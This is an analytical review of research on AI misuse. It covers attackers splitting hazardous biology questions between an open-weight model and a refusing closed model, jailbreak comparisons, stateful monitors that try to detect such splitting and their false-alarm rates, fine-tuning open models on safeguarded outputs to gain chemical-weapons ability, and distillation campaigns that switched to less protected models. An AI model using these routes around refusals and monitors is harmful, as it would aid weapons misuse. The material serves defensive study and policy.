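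Neither version includes a thorough search for ways to misuse one model alone. The researchers added only weak forms of two known jailbreak techniques. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; also appeared as *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*) reports that strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the example hacking tasks that Jones and colleagues provide. If so, an attacker could ask for the script directly.

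Both findings could be correct. Brown and colleagues mention newer models, and the requests in the original experiment openly stated a malicious purpose, which may have caused refusals that the tasks themselves would not. This criticism mostly affects the comparison with the closed model working alone, whose near-zero score may be due more to the wording than to the task. It matters less for the comparison with Mistral and Mixtral, which hardly ever refused and still did worse alone.

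### Questions that closed models refuse

Brown and colleagues wanted tasks for which an attacker would need both models, and existing tests were not suitable. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could already do more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a common test of harmful requests. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and two Claude models answered over 99.9% of these questions without refusing.

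They therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, then filtered these to 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. The last filter kept only questions that small or older open-weight models failed in at least four of five attempts. To check the biology questions, the researchers compared ten models that seldom refuse. Scores on the new questions rose closely with the models' general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), while scores on the WMDP biology questions hardly did (0.11).

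In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B broke each biology question into sub-questions, a closed model answered them, and Qwen chose the final answer. When Qwen did everything itself, it got around 30% right, not much better than guessing among four options. This low score was expected because the researchers had selected questions that Qwen usually got wrong.

They compared this with four jailbreaking methods aimed at the closed model alone. All methods had the same limit on calls to the closed model. They also tried an improved version of splitting, after first training Qwen on 700 examples of how to break up harmless exam questions. The table shows the share of correct answers and includes only the most successful of the four jailbreaks for each closed model.

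| Closed model | Best jailbreak | Splitting, earlier method | Splitting, trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| o1-preview | 76.0% | 60.4% | 64.0% |

With o3, splitting the task more than doubled Qwen's score. o3 refused over 90% of the questions when asked directly, so nearly all of its help came through sub-questions it was willing to answer. The training improved the results with five of the six closed models. Qwen seems to have learned to ask better questions. Its score without a closed model stayed about the same, so the training did not make it noticeably better at biology.

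This fills the gap that Jones and colleagues left, with results less favourable to splitting than one might expect. Brown and colleagues write that splitting works best against the two models that refuse most, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3. Their figures support this for o3, but the best jailbreak and the best version of splitting are tied for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and jailbreaking was clearly better for o1-preview. Choosing the best of four jailbreaks afterwards somewhat favours jailbreaking, because a real attacker would not know in advance which one to use. If jailbreaks work about as well, the main attraction of splitting is that it is harder to notice.

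Two other tests help show where the gain comes from. With GPT-4.1 as the closed model and Mixtral-8x22B as the open-weight one, accuracy rose with the number of sub-questions, but adding more did not help when Mixtral answered them itself. In the other test, on 126 easier questions, the researchers used an open-weight model as a stand-in for the closed one so that they could attack it more thoroughly. Splitting alone reached 84%, and adding jailbreaks for the sub-questions the model still refused raised this only to 87%.

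With 50 questions, each percentage in the table has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so small differences mean little. The answer key is also unreliable, because it consists of the answers that several strong models agreed on. If those models share a mistake, a closed model that makes the same mistake would lead Qwen to an answer that is marked correct. Some of the measured uplift could therefore reflect agreement among similar models rather than better biology.

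The uplift was smaller for cybersecurity. Closed models refused those questions much less often, so splitting the task could recover fewer refused answers. With only 15 questions, this result is only weak evidence.

### Stronger open-weight models gain less

Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger open-weight models, using six sub-questions each time and no special training.

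| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

Llama 3.1 405B appears to gain the most, 47 points when paired with Gemini 2.5. But Brown and colleagues explain that Llama and Kimi K2 scored low alone partly because they refused many of the questions. An attacker could get some of the same improvement without a closed model by removing those refusals. The table doesn't include uncensored versions of these two models, or a test where one model handles every part of the split task, so we can't tell how much of their gain came from knowledge they lacked and how much from avoiding refusals by splitting the questions.

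The two Qwen models are a better guide, since they already score high on their own. They gained between 0 and 20 points. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5 and 12 points from Gemini 2.5, with a standard error of 6 in both cases, whereas the small Qwen2.5-7B had gained nearly 40 points from o3. The comparison isn't exact, because the closed models differ and the researchers chose questions that are hard for small models. Still, it suggests that an attacker who can run a large open-weight model has much less reason to use a closed one.

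### Detecting the attacker from the sub-questions

To test whether a provider could detect the splitting, Brown and colleagues gave a classifier two kinds of requests. Those from attempts to answer the new, refused questions counted as harmful, and those from attempts to answer ordinary WMDP questions counted as harmless. The test is demanding because both kinds are about hazardous biology, so it is more like telling an attacker from a working biologist than from someone asking about an unrelated topic.

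AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on sub-questions. After further training on a fifth of the data, which included examples of this attack, its AUC rose to 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on sub-questions, so sub-questions were still harder to recognise.

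Stateful monitoring judges each request together with earlier ones. Brown and colleagues keep a short list of each user's most suspicious requests so far, because storing everything would soon overload the monitor and keeping only the latest requests would drop older harmful ones. When a new request arrives, the monitor reads it together with the list and judges whether the user seems to be working towards something harmful. This works only if harmful sub-questions look at least slightly more suspicious, on average, than the user's other requests.

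With the list, the trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, while Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3 70B's greater ability to reason over material in its prompt. That makes sense, since the monitor has to detect what several innocent-looking questions have in common.

Despite an AUC of 0.86, false alarms are a serious problem. The researchers set the detector to catch 90% of harmful cases and measured precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. When one in a hundred of an attacker's requests was harmful, precision was 1.5% for requests judged one at a time and 13.0% with the list. When one in ten was harmful, it was 15.6% and 18.7%. The list therefore helps most when harmful requests are rare, and precision with the list stayed between 13% and 19% even when only one request in four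 thousand was harmful.

That still leaves more than four false alarms for every correct one. In the paper's design, the provider denies all further requests from a flagged user, which would lock out many legitimate biologists. A provider could more reasonably use the detector to choose which accounts a person should review. Precision also depends on the share of users who are attackers, which would be very small on a real service. The method assumes that the provider can connect an attacker's requests to one user, a problem that later work on monitoring takes up.

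## Training an open-weight model on a closed model's harmless answers

In an elicitation attack, the attacker collects a closed model's answers to harmless questions in a field close to the harmful task, then fine-tunes an uncensored open-weight model on them. The attacker needs the closed model only to collect these answers, whereas an attacker who splits tasks between two models has to return to the closed one for each new task, giving the provider another chance to notice each time. The trained model runs on a machine that no provider monitors, so closing the attacker's account doesn't stop them from using it or giving copies to other people.

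Fine-tuning a large model takes more hardware and expertise than prompting it. The attacker also has to choose the training questions in advance, whereas someone who still has access to the closed model can ask it about problems as they come up.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, tested whether training on harmless answers is enough to elicit harmful capabilities. The team, mostly from Anthropic, used eight tasks about chemical weapons that Anthropic researchers had earlier written to test the company's classifiers. They started with abliterated versions of four open-weight models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they trained each model on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to about 5,000 questions about making harmless, well-known chemicals.

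The researchers first had a model rate every chemical for possible use in weapons and dropped any that scored above a low limit. A real attacker would skip this step, but the researchers wanted any improvement to come from harmless material, so that a better filter for harmful material would not have prevented it.

### Performance gap recovered

Kaunismaa and colleagues report their results as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

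PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is the score on a task, W is the weak (open-weight) model before training, F is the same model after fine-tuning, and S is the strong closed model with its refusals bypassed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the open-weight model scores 2.0 before training and 2.8 after, and the closed model scores 4.0. Training closed 0.8 points of the 2.0-point gap, so the PGR is 40%. A negative PGR means training made the open-weight model worse, and a PGR above 100% means the fine-tuned model scored higher than the closed model.

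PGR is a relative measure, so if the closed model in the example had scored 6.0, the same improvement would have been a PGR of only 20%. A PGR of 40% does not mean that the model completes 40% of the tasks or that its instructions would work 40% of the time.

Averaged over the eight tasks, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best result of the four models. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%.

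Two controls tested whether the closed model was necessary. In the first, the open-weight models trained on high-school to undergraduate chemistry textbooks, which supplied a similar amount of text to Claude's answers (14 million tokens, or word fragments, compared with 9.7 million). In the second, they trained on questions and answers they had written themselves, to show any benefit from the training procedure alone. Both controls produced only small gains or losses. The second is more convincing because its training material had the same form as Claude's. Introductory textbooks teach principles more than procedures, so the first control does not rule out that some other public text would have worked nearly as well as Claude's answers.

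### How far the grading can be trusted

Anthropic had earlier graded these tasks by counting technical keywords. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that this often missed errors that would ruin a procedure, so they developed another grading method. A jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each answer with reference answers from other models, one intermediate goal at a time, and gave a score from 0 to 8, where 4 meant as good as the references. This grader tends to prefer longer answers, so the researchers kept the answers close to a set length.

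Both methods were then checked against human experts on chemical weapons, who judged which answer in each of 120 pairs would help an attacker more. The pairs covered four of the eight tasks. In a separate check, a model planted realistic mistakes in good answers.

| | Counting keywords | Comparing with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 75% | 88% |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 10.5% | 50.9% |
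| Gap recovered by Llama 3.3 70B | 61.5% | 38.8% |

Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed with the experts 72% of the time, so counting keywords was hardly better than measuring length. The 38.8% is therefore the more believable of the two results. But the better method still missed about half of the planted mistakes, and in this subject one mistake can make the whole procedure useless.

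A third check compared models with published, expert-checked procedures for making harmless chemicals. On the 0-to-8 scale, the published procedures scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6 and Llama 0.8. The grader put the real procedures first, which is reassuring, but Claude scored well below them. If Llama also recovered 39% of its gap to Claude on these harmless tasks, it would score about 1.5, so it could recover part of that gap and still fall far short of a procedure known to work.

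Nobody carried out any of the procedures in a laboratory, and the experts also judged only text. The experiment covered only eight tasks, and the average hides large differences between them. Gains were mostly smallest on the tasks about making a substance, where an attacker arguably most needs help. The experiment is good evidence that training on harmless answers can improve a model's harmful written answers, but much weaker evidence about how many more people could make a weapon.

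### A newer closed model makes the attack stronger

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap when the researchers trained it on harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 71.1% when they used answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus. Answers from successive OpenAI models also produced steadily larger gains.

The researchers kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model S in the formula, so the 71.1% means that Llama closed 71.1% of the gap to that model, not to the newer Claude that taught it. On one task, Llama far surpassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a PGR of about 180%. In a simple average of eight tasks, that one result would contribute more than 22 of the 71 points.

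Even so, the trend matters for anyone who releases weights, because a closed model released a year later could make the open-weight model more dangerous than it was in the developer's tests. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers test for this kind of uplift before release and allow for future closed models, though they don't explain how to estimate the uplift from models that don't exist yet.

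More training data also helped, up to a point that depended on the task. Some scores were still rising at 10,000 examples, while others stopped improving after 500. An attacker therefore needs only thousands of answers.

### Answers from other fields help much less

The subject of the harmless questions made a large difference. In this experiment Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the training data and Llama 3.3 70B was always the student. Llama recovered 33.7% of the gap after training on the field closest to the test and 28.6% after training on other questions from the same branch of chemistry. It recovered 16.9% with biology, and only 7.4% and 11.2% with two sets of questions from another branch of chemistry. (The 33.7% is lower than the earlier 38.8% because the researchers generated the questions differently.)

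Answers in all these fields were similar in length and format. If Llama had learned only Claude's style, training on the distant fields should have helped about as much as training on the near ones. Some of the gain may still come from style, since even the least helpful field gave a small improvement, about twice its standard error.

What Llama learned is less clear. For each of four tasks, the researchers checked 40 of its answers for a correct overall sequence of steps. On one task, the share of answers with a correct sequence rose from 0% to 11% after training, so the harmless data apparently taught the model something harmful that it had not produced before. But the share fell from 23% to 0% on another task and hardly changed on the other two. When the researchers put the correct sequence in the prompt, the trained model generally used it at least as well as the untrained one did. So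 the training seems to have improved Llama's general handling of chemistry at least as much as its knowledge of dangerous facts, which would make it more useful to an attacker who can look up the facts elsewhere.

Kaunismaa and colleagues call the sharp fall between fields somewhat promising for defenders. A provider could weaken this attack by restricting a fairly narrow area around the dangerous subject rather than all of science, but honest people work in that area too.

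### What the closed model's safeguards prevented

To measure how much protection refusals provide, the researchers compared harmless training data with openly harmful data. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce both sets and removed from the harmful set anything that mentioned the chemicals in the eight test tasks. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 50.9% of the gap with the harmful data and 33.7% with the harmless data. Limiting an attacker to answers that the safeguards allow therefore reduced the gain by about a third (17.2 / 50.9).

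This comparison covers only training data, and Claude's refusals still stop an attacker from getting help with the target task by asking directly. Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, at 71.1%, improved Llama more than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

The researchers also tried a much stricter system, a demonstration version of Claude with classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, including one about the easiest and safest chemical to make, which stopped the first version of the attack. The researchers then wrote different harmless questions that the system would answer, and kept 4,035 of the answers. After training on these, Llama recovered 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% it recovered with the original kind of question and an unguarded Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

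No company could sell a general assistant that refuses almost every chemistry question, and even that level of refusal did not prevent the effect. To block the second set as well, the assistant would have had to refuse questions about ordinary subjects with no visible connection to weapons. The result supports Glukhov and colleagues' theoretical argument about filters that check one output at a time. Kaunismaa and colleagues did not test whether a provider could notice one customer asking thousands of related questions, but they suggest that providers vet customers before giving them access to advanced scientific abilities.

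### When a rival lab does the copying

AI companies use a similar method, called distillation, on a far larger scale. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. This is an ordinary way to make a smaller, cheaper model, and developers often distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, uses "illicit distillation" to mean a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy another company's model without permission.

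A lab that trains its model on a closed model's answers usually wants to improve a product, not build a weapon. But several of the accused labs publish their models' weights, so abilities that a closed provider keeps behind safeguards could pass into a model that anyone can download. People could then get those abilities without carrying out an elicitation attack.

Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of campaigns that it detected after February 2026, and gives totals for five of them:

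| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover such different periods that they are a poor way to rank the labs. DeepSeek's total works out to about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's to about 250,000. Of the other two labs, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company to resell access and collect the exchanges.

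Some of the exchanges began with customers' requests rather than questions that a lab wrote for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as if their models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. Many of those requests would have been everyday work such as programming.

Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, when it counted more than 16 million exchanges. In a June letter to two US senators, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba. The June and September counts cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together.

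### The replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Standard reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter, and The Edge Singapore reports that the company had no comment.

The Chinese government has answered at more length, though its main statement was a response to the US government and came the day before Anthropic's September report. Three American agencies had just issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that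 developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, defended the technique in a similar way in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

This defends distillation in general, which Anthropic also accepts as legitimate, but it does not address the specific allegations of false accounts and secretly forwarded requests. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a more direct objection. After the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of using Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi K3 model, researchers told the South China Morning Post that proof was lacking, and some pointed to technical innovations in the model itself.

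Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to specific labs with high confidence, and it can see account records that outsiders cannot. But it competes with those labs and has long supported export controls against China. Google and OpenAI made similar accusations in February (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*), and OpenAI accused Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). These accusations make it more likely that large-scale copying happened, but Google and OpenAI also compete with the labs they accuse.

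### Copied ability and actual misuse

The number of exchanges indicates how much a lab may have collected, not how much its model learned. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did with Llama. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but publishes no such comparison, and the labs have many other ways to improve their models.

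Anthropic goes further, saying its own research found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because the student picks up general reasoning. This is somewhat at odds with the chemistry experiment, in which answers from a neighbouring branch of chemistry recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The findings could both be true, because Alibaba's alleged campaign was some 30,000 times larger than the 5,000 answers in the main chemistry experiment, and it targeted Claude's written-out reasoning, which may carry over to new subjects better than finished answers do. But Anthropic gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether the effect is large or barely measurable.

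The case closest to an elicitation attack involves Z.ai. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, the lab collected solutions to hacking puzzles from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. The lab had first tried Claude Fable, but Fable's stricter cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so it moved to models it judged less protected. Safeguards can evidently hinder the copying of a particular skill, at least until the copier finds a provider with weaker safeguards. Ruberry reports that Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, but it is unknown how much of that skill came from the copied solutions and how much from Z.ai's own work.

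None of these seven cases involves someone using a distilled model to hurt anybody. Anthropic describes separate attacks elsewhere in its report, but its account of distillation ends with the training of the new models. It predicts misuse on the grounds that Claude's safeguards do not pass to the student. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also argues that publishing a distilled model's weights would spread its abilities beyond any government's control. Claude's classifiers and account bans do not pass to the student, because they were never in Claude's answers. A lab can still train its own model to refuse, and Z.ai co-wrote Tse and colleagues' risk framework for open-weight models. But if a lab publishes its model's weights, other people can remove those refusals, as they can with any open-weight model.

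## Adding web search and specialist tools to an open-weight model

An attacker can also extend an open-weight model's abilities without using a closed model. Search engines are open to everyone, and much scientific software is free to download. A scaffold can connect a model to either without changing its weights, although further training can teach the model to use them better.

### What search adds

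A model's weights contain nothing published after its training ended, and they store rare details less reliably than common ones. A search tool can retrieve both newer material and rare details. It also lets the model check an answer against a source before giving it, which is useful because models sometimes produce false details when they lack the correct ones.

Search helps less with judgement. A model may find three pages that disagree, or a correct procedure that doesn't suit the available equipment, and it still has to detect the problem. Search also can't supply the laboratory know-how that biologists call "tacit knowledge", which people gain mostly by doing the work or watching others do it.

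### Training gpt-oss to use a browser

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues, is still the most detailed account of adding search to an open-weight model for misuse. They assumed a skilled, well-funded attacker who could also collect specialist training data and run reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

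To remove refusals, the researchers rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. For biology, they also trained the model on questions in the field and had it practice with a web browser, so that it learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. The released gpt-oss could already browse, and this training was meant to improve that ability.

Some of the training material would be hard for an attacker to get, including private question sets and the data OpenAI had used to train its own web research product. The researchers also used o3, a closed model, to insert errors into laboratory protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. A closed model therefore contributed to this result too, though only through the training data.

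The trained model improved substantially on many biology tests, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing. The largest gain was on the long-answer test where the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so that result is poor evidence of how much browsing helped. The other three tests in the main comparison rarely provoke refusals, so they are better evidence of what the browser and the extra training added. On these, the trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other two.

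The trained gpt-oss remained weakest at finding faults in laboratory protocols. For one test, experts with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, none of which could be found online, and wrote questions about what had gone wrong when a step failed. The model did worse than the experts, even though the researchers had added training data for this skill. A browser can supply background, but the model has to work out the fault itself.

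The researchers also ran several copies of the model on the same question and took the most common answer. This did not improve results further on the two biology tests where they tried it, probably because copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge.

OpenAI had already cut several sets of biology-related text in gpt-oss's original training data by about half. This seems to have made little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. This doesn't conflict with the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested much stricter filtering.

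### Why the browser hardly helped with hacking

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a browser and a command-line terminal with professional security tools. They then tested it on harder puzzles written for professionals and on five cyber ranges, simulated networks that require a longer series of steps.

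Its score on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. On the cyber ranges, o3 and every version of gpt-oss scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints.

Removing refusals and adding browsing had both helped in biology, but neither helped much here. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The researchers had blocked every website they could find that contained solutions, so that the model could not look up the answers. That makes sense for a test, but an attacker facing a well-known software flaw could read what others have published about it. The 4% is therefore a better guide to how much browsing helps with unfamiliar problems than with attacks that are already documented.

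Most of the failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches too early. They had little to do with missing information.

Using only simple scaffolds, Wallace and colleagues tried three more methods, none of which added more than four percentage points:

- They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal model, a precursor to o3.
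- At each step, they had gpt-oss propose several actions and choose the best one.
- They let it retry whole challenges.

The fine-tuning result contrasts with the chemistry experiments, where answers from a closed model raised an open-weight model's scores. One likely reason is that gpt-oss already had extensive training in tool use, so it had less to learn from the examples.

The researchers estimated from the retries that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

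### Newer models with search

These results are from 2025, and newer open-weight models do far better without search. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48% and 61% without tools. The median expert scores below 31%. For questions of this kind, an attacker with a recent open-weight model needs search less than one with gpt-oss did.

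Reflection AI provided web search in one test, a computer exercise on evading the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Kimi K3 did best with an average of 46.2%, and Beam averaged 27.9%. Some models looked up methods online, but most relied mainly on the software installed for the task. Because all the models had search, the scores don't show how much it helped.

Retrying seems to have helped more here than it did with gpt-oss. Beam's score rose to 51.6% when only the best of its three attempts at each problem counted. But a panel of AI judges used a scoring guide to pick the best attempts, and an attacker would have to recognise them without one.

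Weaker models may do worse with tools. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a harmless test of how well models come up with scientific ideas, the quarter of models that scored lowest without tools lost an average of 0.18 points with them, while the strongest quarter gained 0.76. The average gain over all 28 models was 0.34, and nine models did not improve. If misuse tasks follow the same pattern, the small uncensored models that people run on laptops would gain the least from a search tool.

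### People with only the internet

A large gain from adding search to a model may not matter much if a person could have done the same search without the model. Anthropic therefore argues for comparing AI with the internet, the most easily accessible alternative.

Anthropic ran trials on this principle in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists this kind of trial for Anthropic but for none of the six other developers it covers, including DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu, which publish model weights.

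*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices access to several models at once. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did longer computer tasks, mostly one task each under one condition. The models were closed ones such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and participants could also use a Google product that searches the web and writes research reports.

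| Task | Internet only | Internet plus models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions on laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Dividing a DNA sequence into pieces for assembly | 16.7% | 77.8% | not given |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given |

Zhang and colleagues write that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with models were right about three and a half times as often, which is still a large effect. The comparison with experts is less certain because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

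The long virology task was the only one of the eight task sets where models didn't help. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suggest turned a search problem into a reading exercise. If they are right, much of the models' help on the other tasks may have come from finding the right source. But model refusals and an accidental omission from the participants' instructions also affected this task, so the result is weak evidence.

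People with access to the models often did worse than the models alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices who could consult several models scored 25.3%. About half of the participants said they were unsure how to interpret different models' answers.

The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any trouble with safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which would not call for a refusal.

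### From the computer to the laboratory

The largest trial of laboratory work found a much smaller effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, and participants could use several at once. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that simulated the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

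Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results for individual steps are somewhat more favorable to the models. On growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes a slight disadvantage, but a fourfold increase is very unlikely for the models of mid-2025. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea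 that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

Some participants used the wrong DNA or an unsuitable method, so a lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right pieces, of whom only 12 finished the task. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21% (12 out of 56).

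Rodriguez and colleagues trace many of these errors to bad advice from the models, and report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit. The 41% is probably too high for participants as a whole, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak are biologists from SecureBio, the biosecurity group that also worked on the reanalysis. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells. But very few people in either group completed all the core tasks, and the researchers had provided a fully equipped laboratory.

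Later closed models seem to help more with planning. Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the results, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people who used the model as an agent. People using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. These figures are second-hand and describe written protocols, so they do not show that the gap between planning and laboratory work has closed.

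Reflection AI's open-weight trial lacked the most important comparison, a group with only the internet. The company gave ten novices Beam and ten others Kimi K3, and gave them all five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person with Kimi scored 56. The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros are consistent with that, but participants could use only their assigned model, while an attacker could add a search engine and a second model.

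### Scientific software operated by a language model

Biological design software does narrow technical jobs, such as predicting the effects of changing a protein. Much of it is available to anyone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites researchers who counted 1,107 AI-based biological tools. They examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source part. Of those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

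GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language-model agents can now do some of the design work themselves. This could let less skilled people use such programs and let experts test many more designs.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of the effect of adding tools. It scores the risk of mutations that language models design on a computer. The average score rose by about a third, from 0.359 when models answered without tools to 0.475 when they could use design software over several rounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, gained 0.21, and the closed Claude Fable 5 gained 0.47. Some of the increase may come from having several rounds to improve an answer rather than from the software.

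Models that scored lower without tools tended to gain more from them, the opposite of the pattern in *AgentIdeaBench*. This may be because design software does much of the difficult work, so a weak model may need only to run it correctly, whereas a model looking for a new scientific idea has to judge what it finds. The software helped much less when it measured a different property from the one the task required, although most models still improved somewhat.

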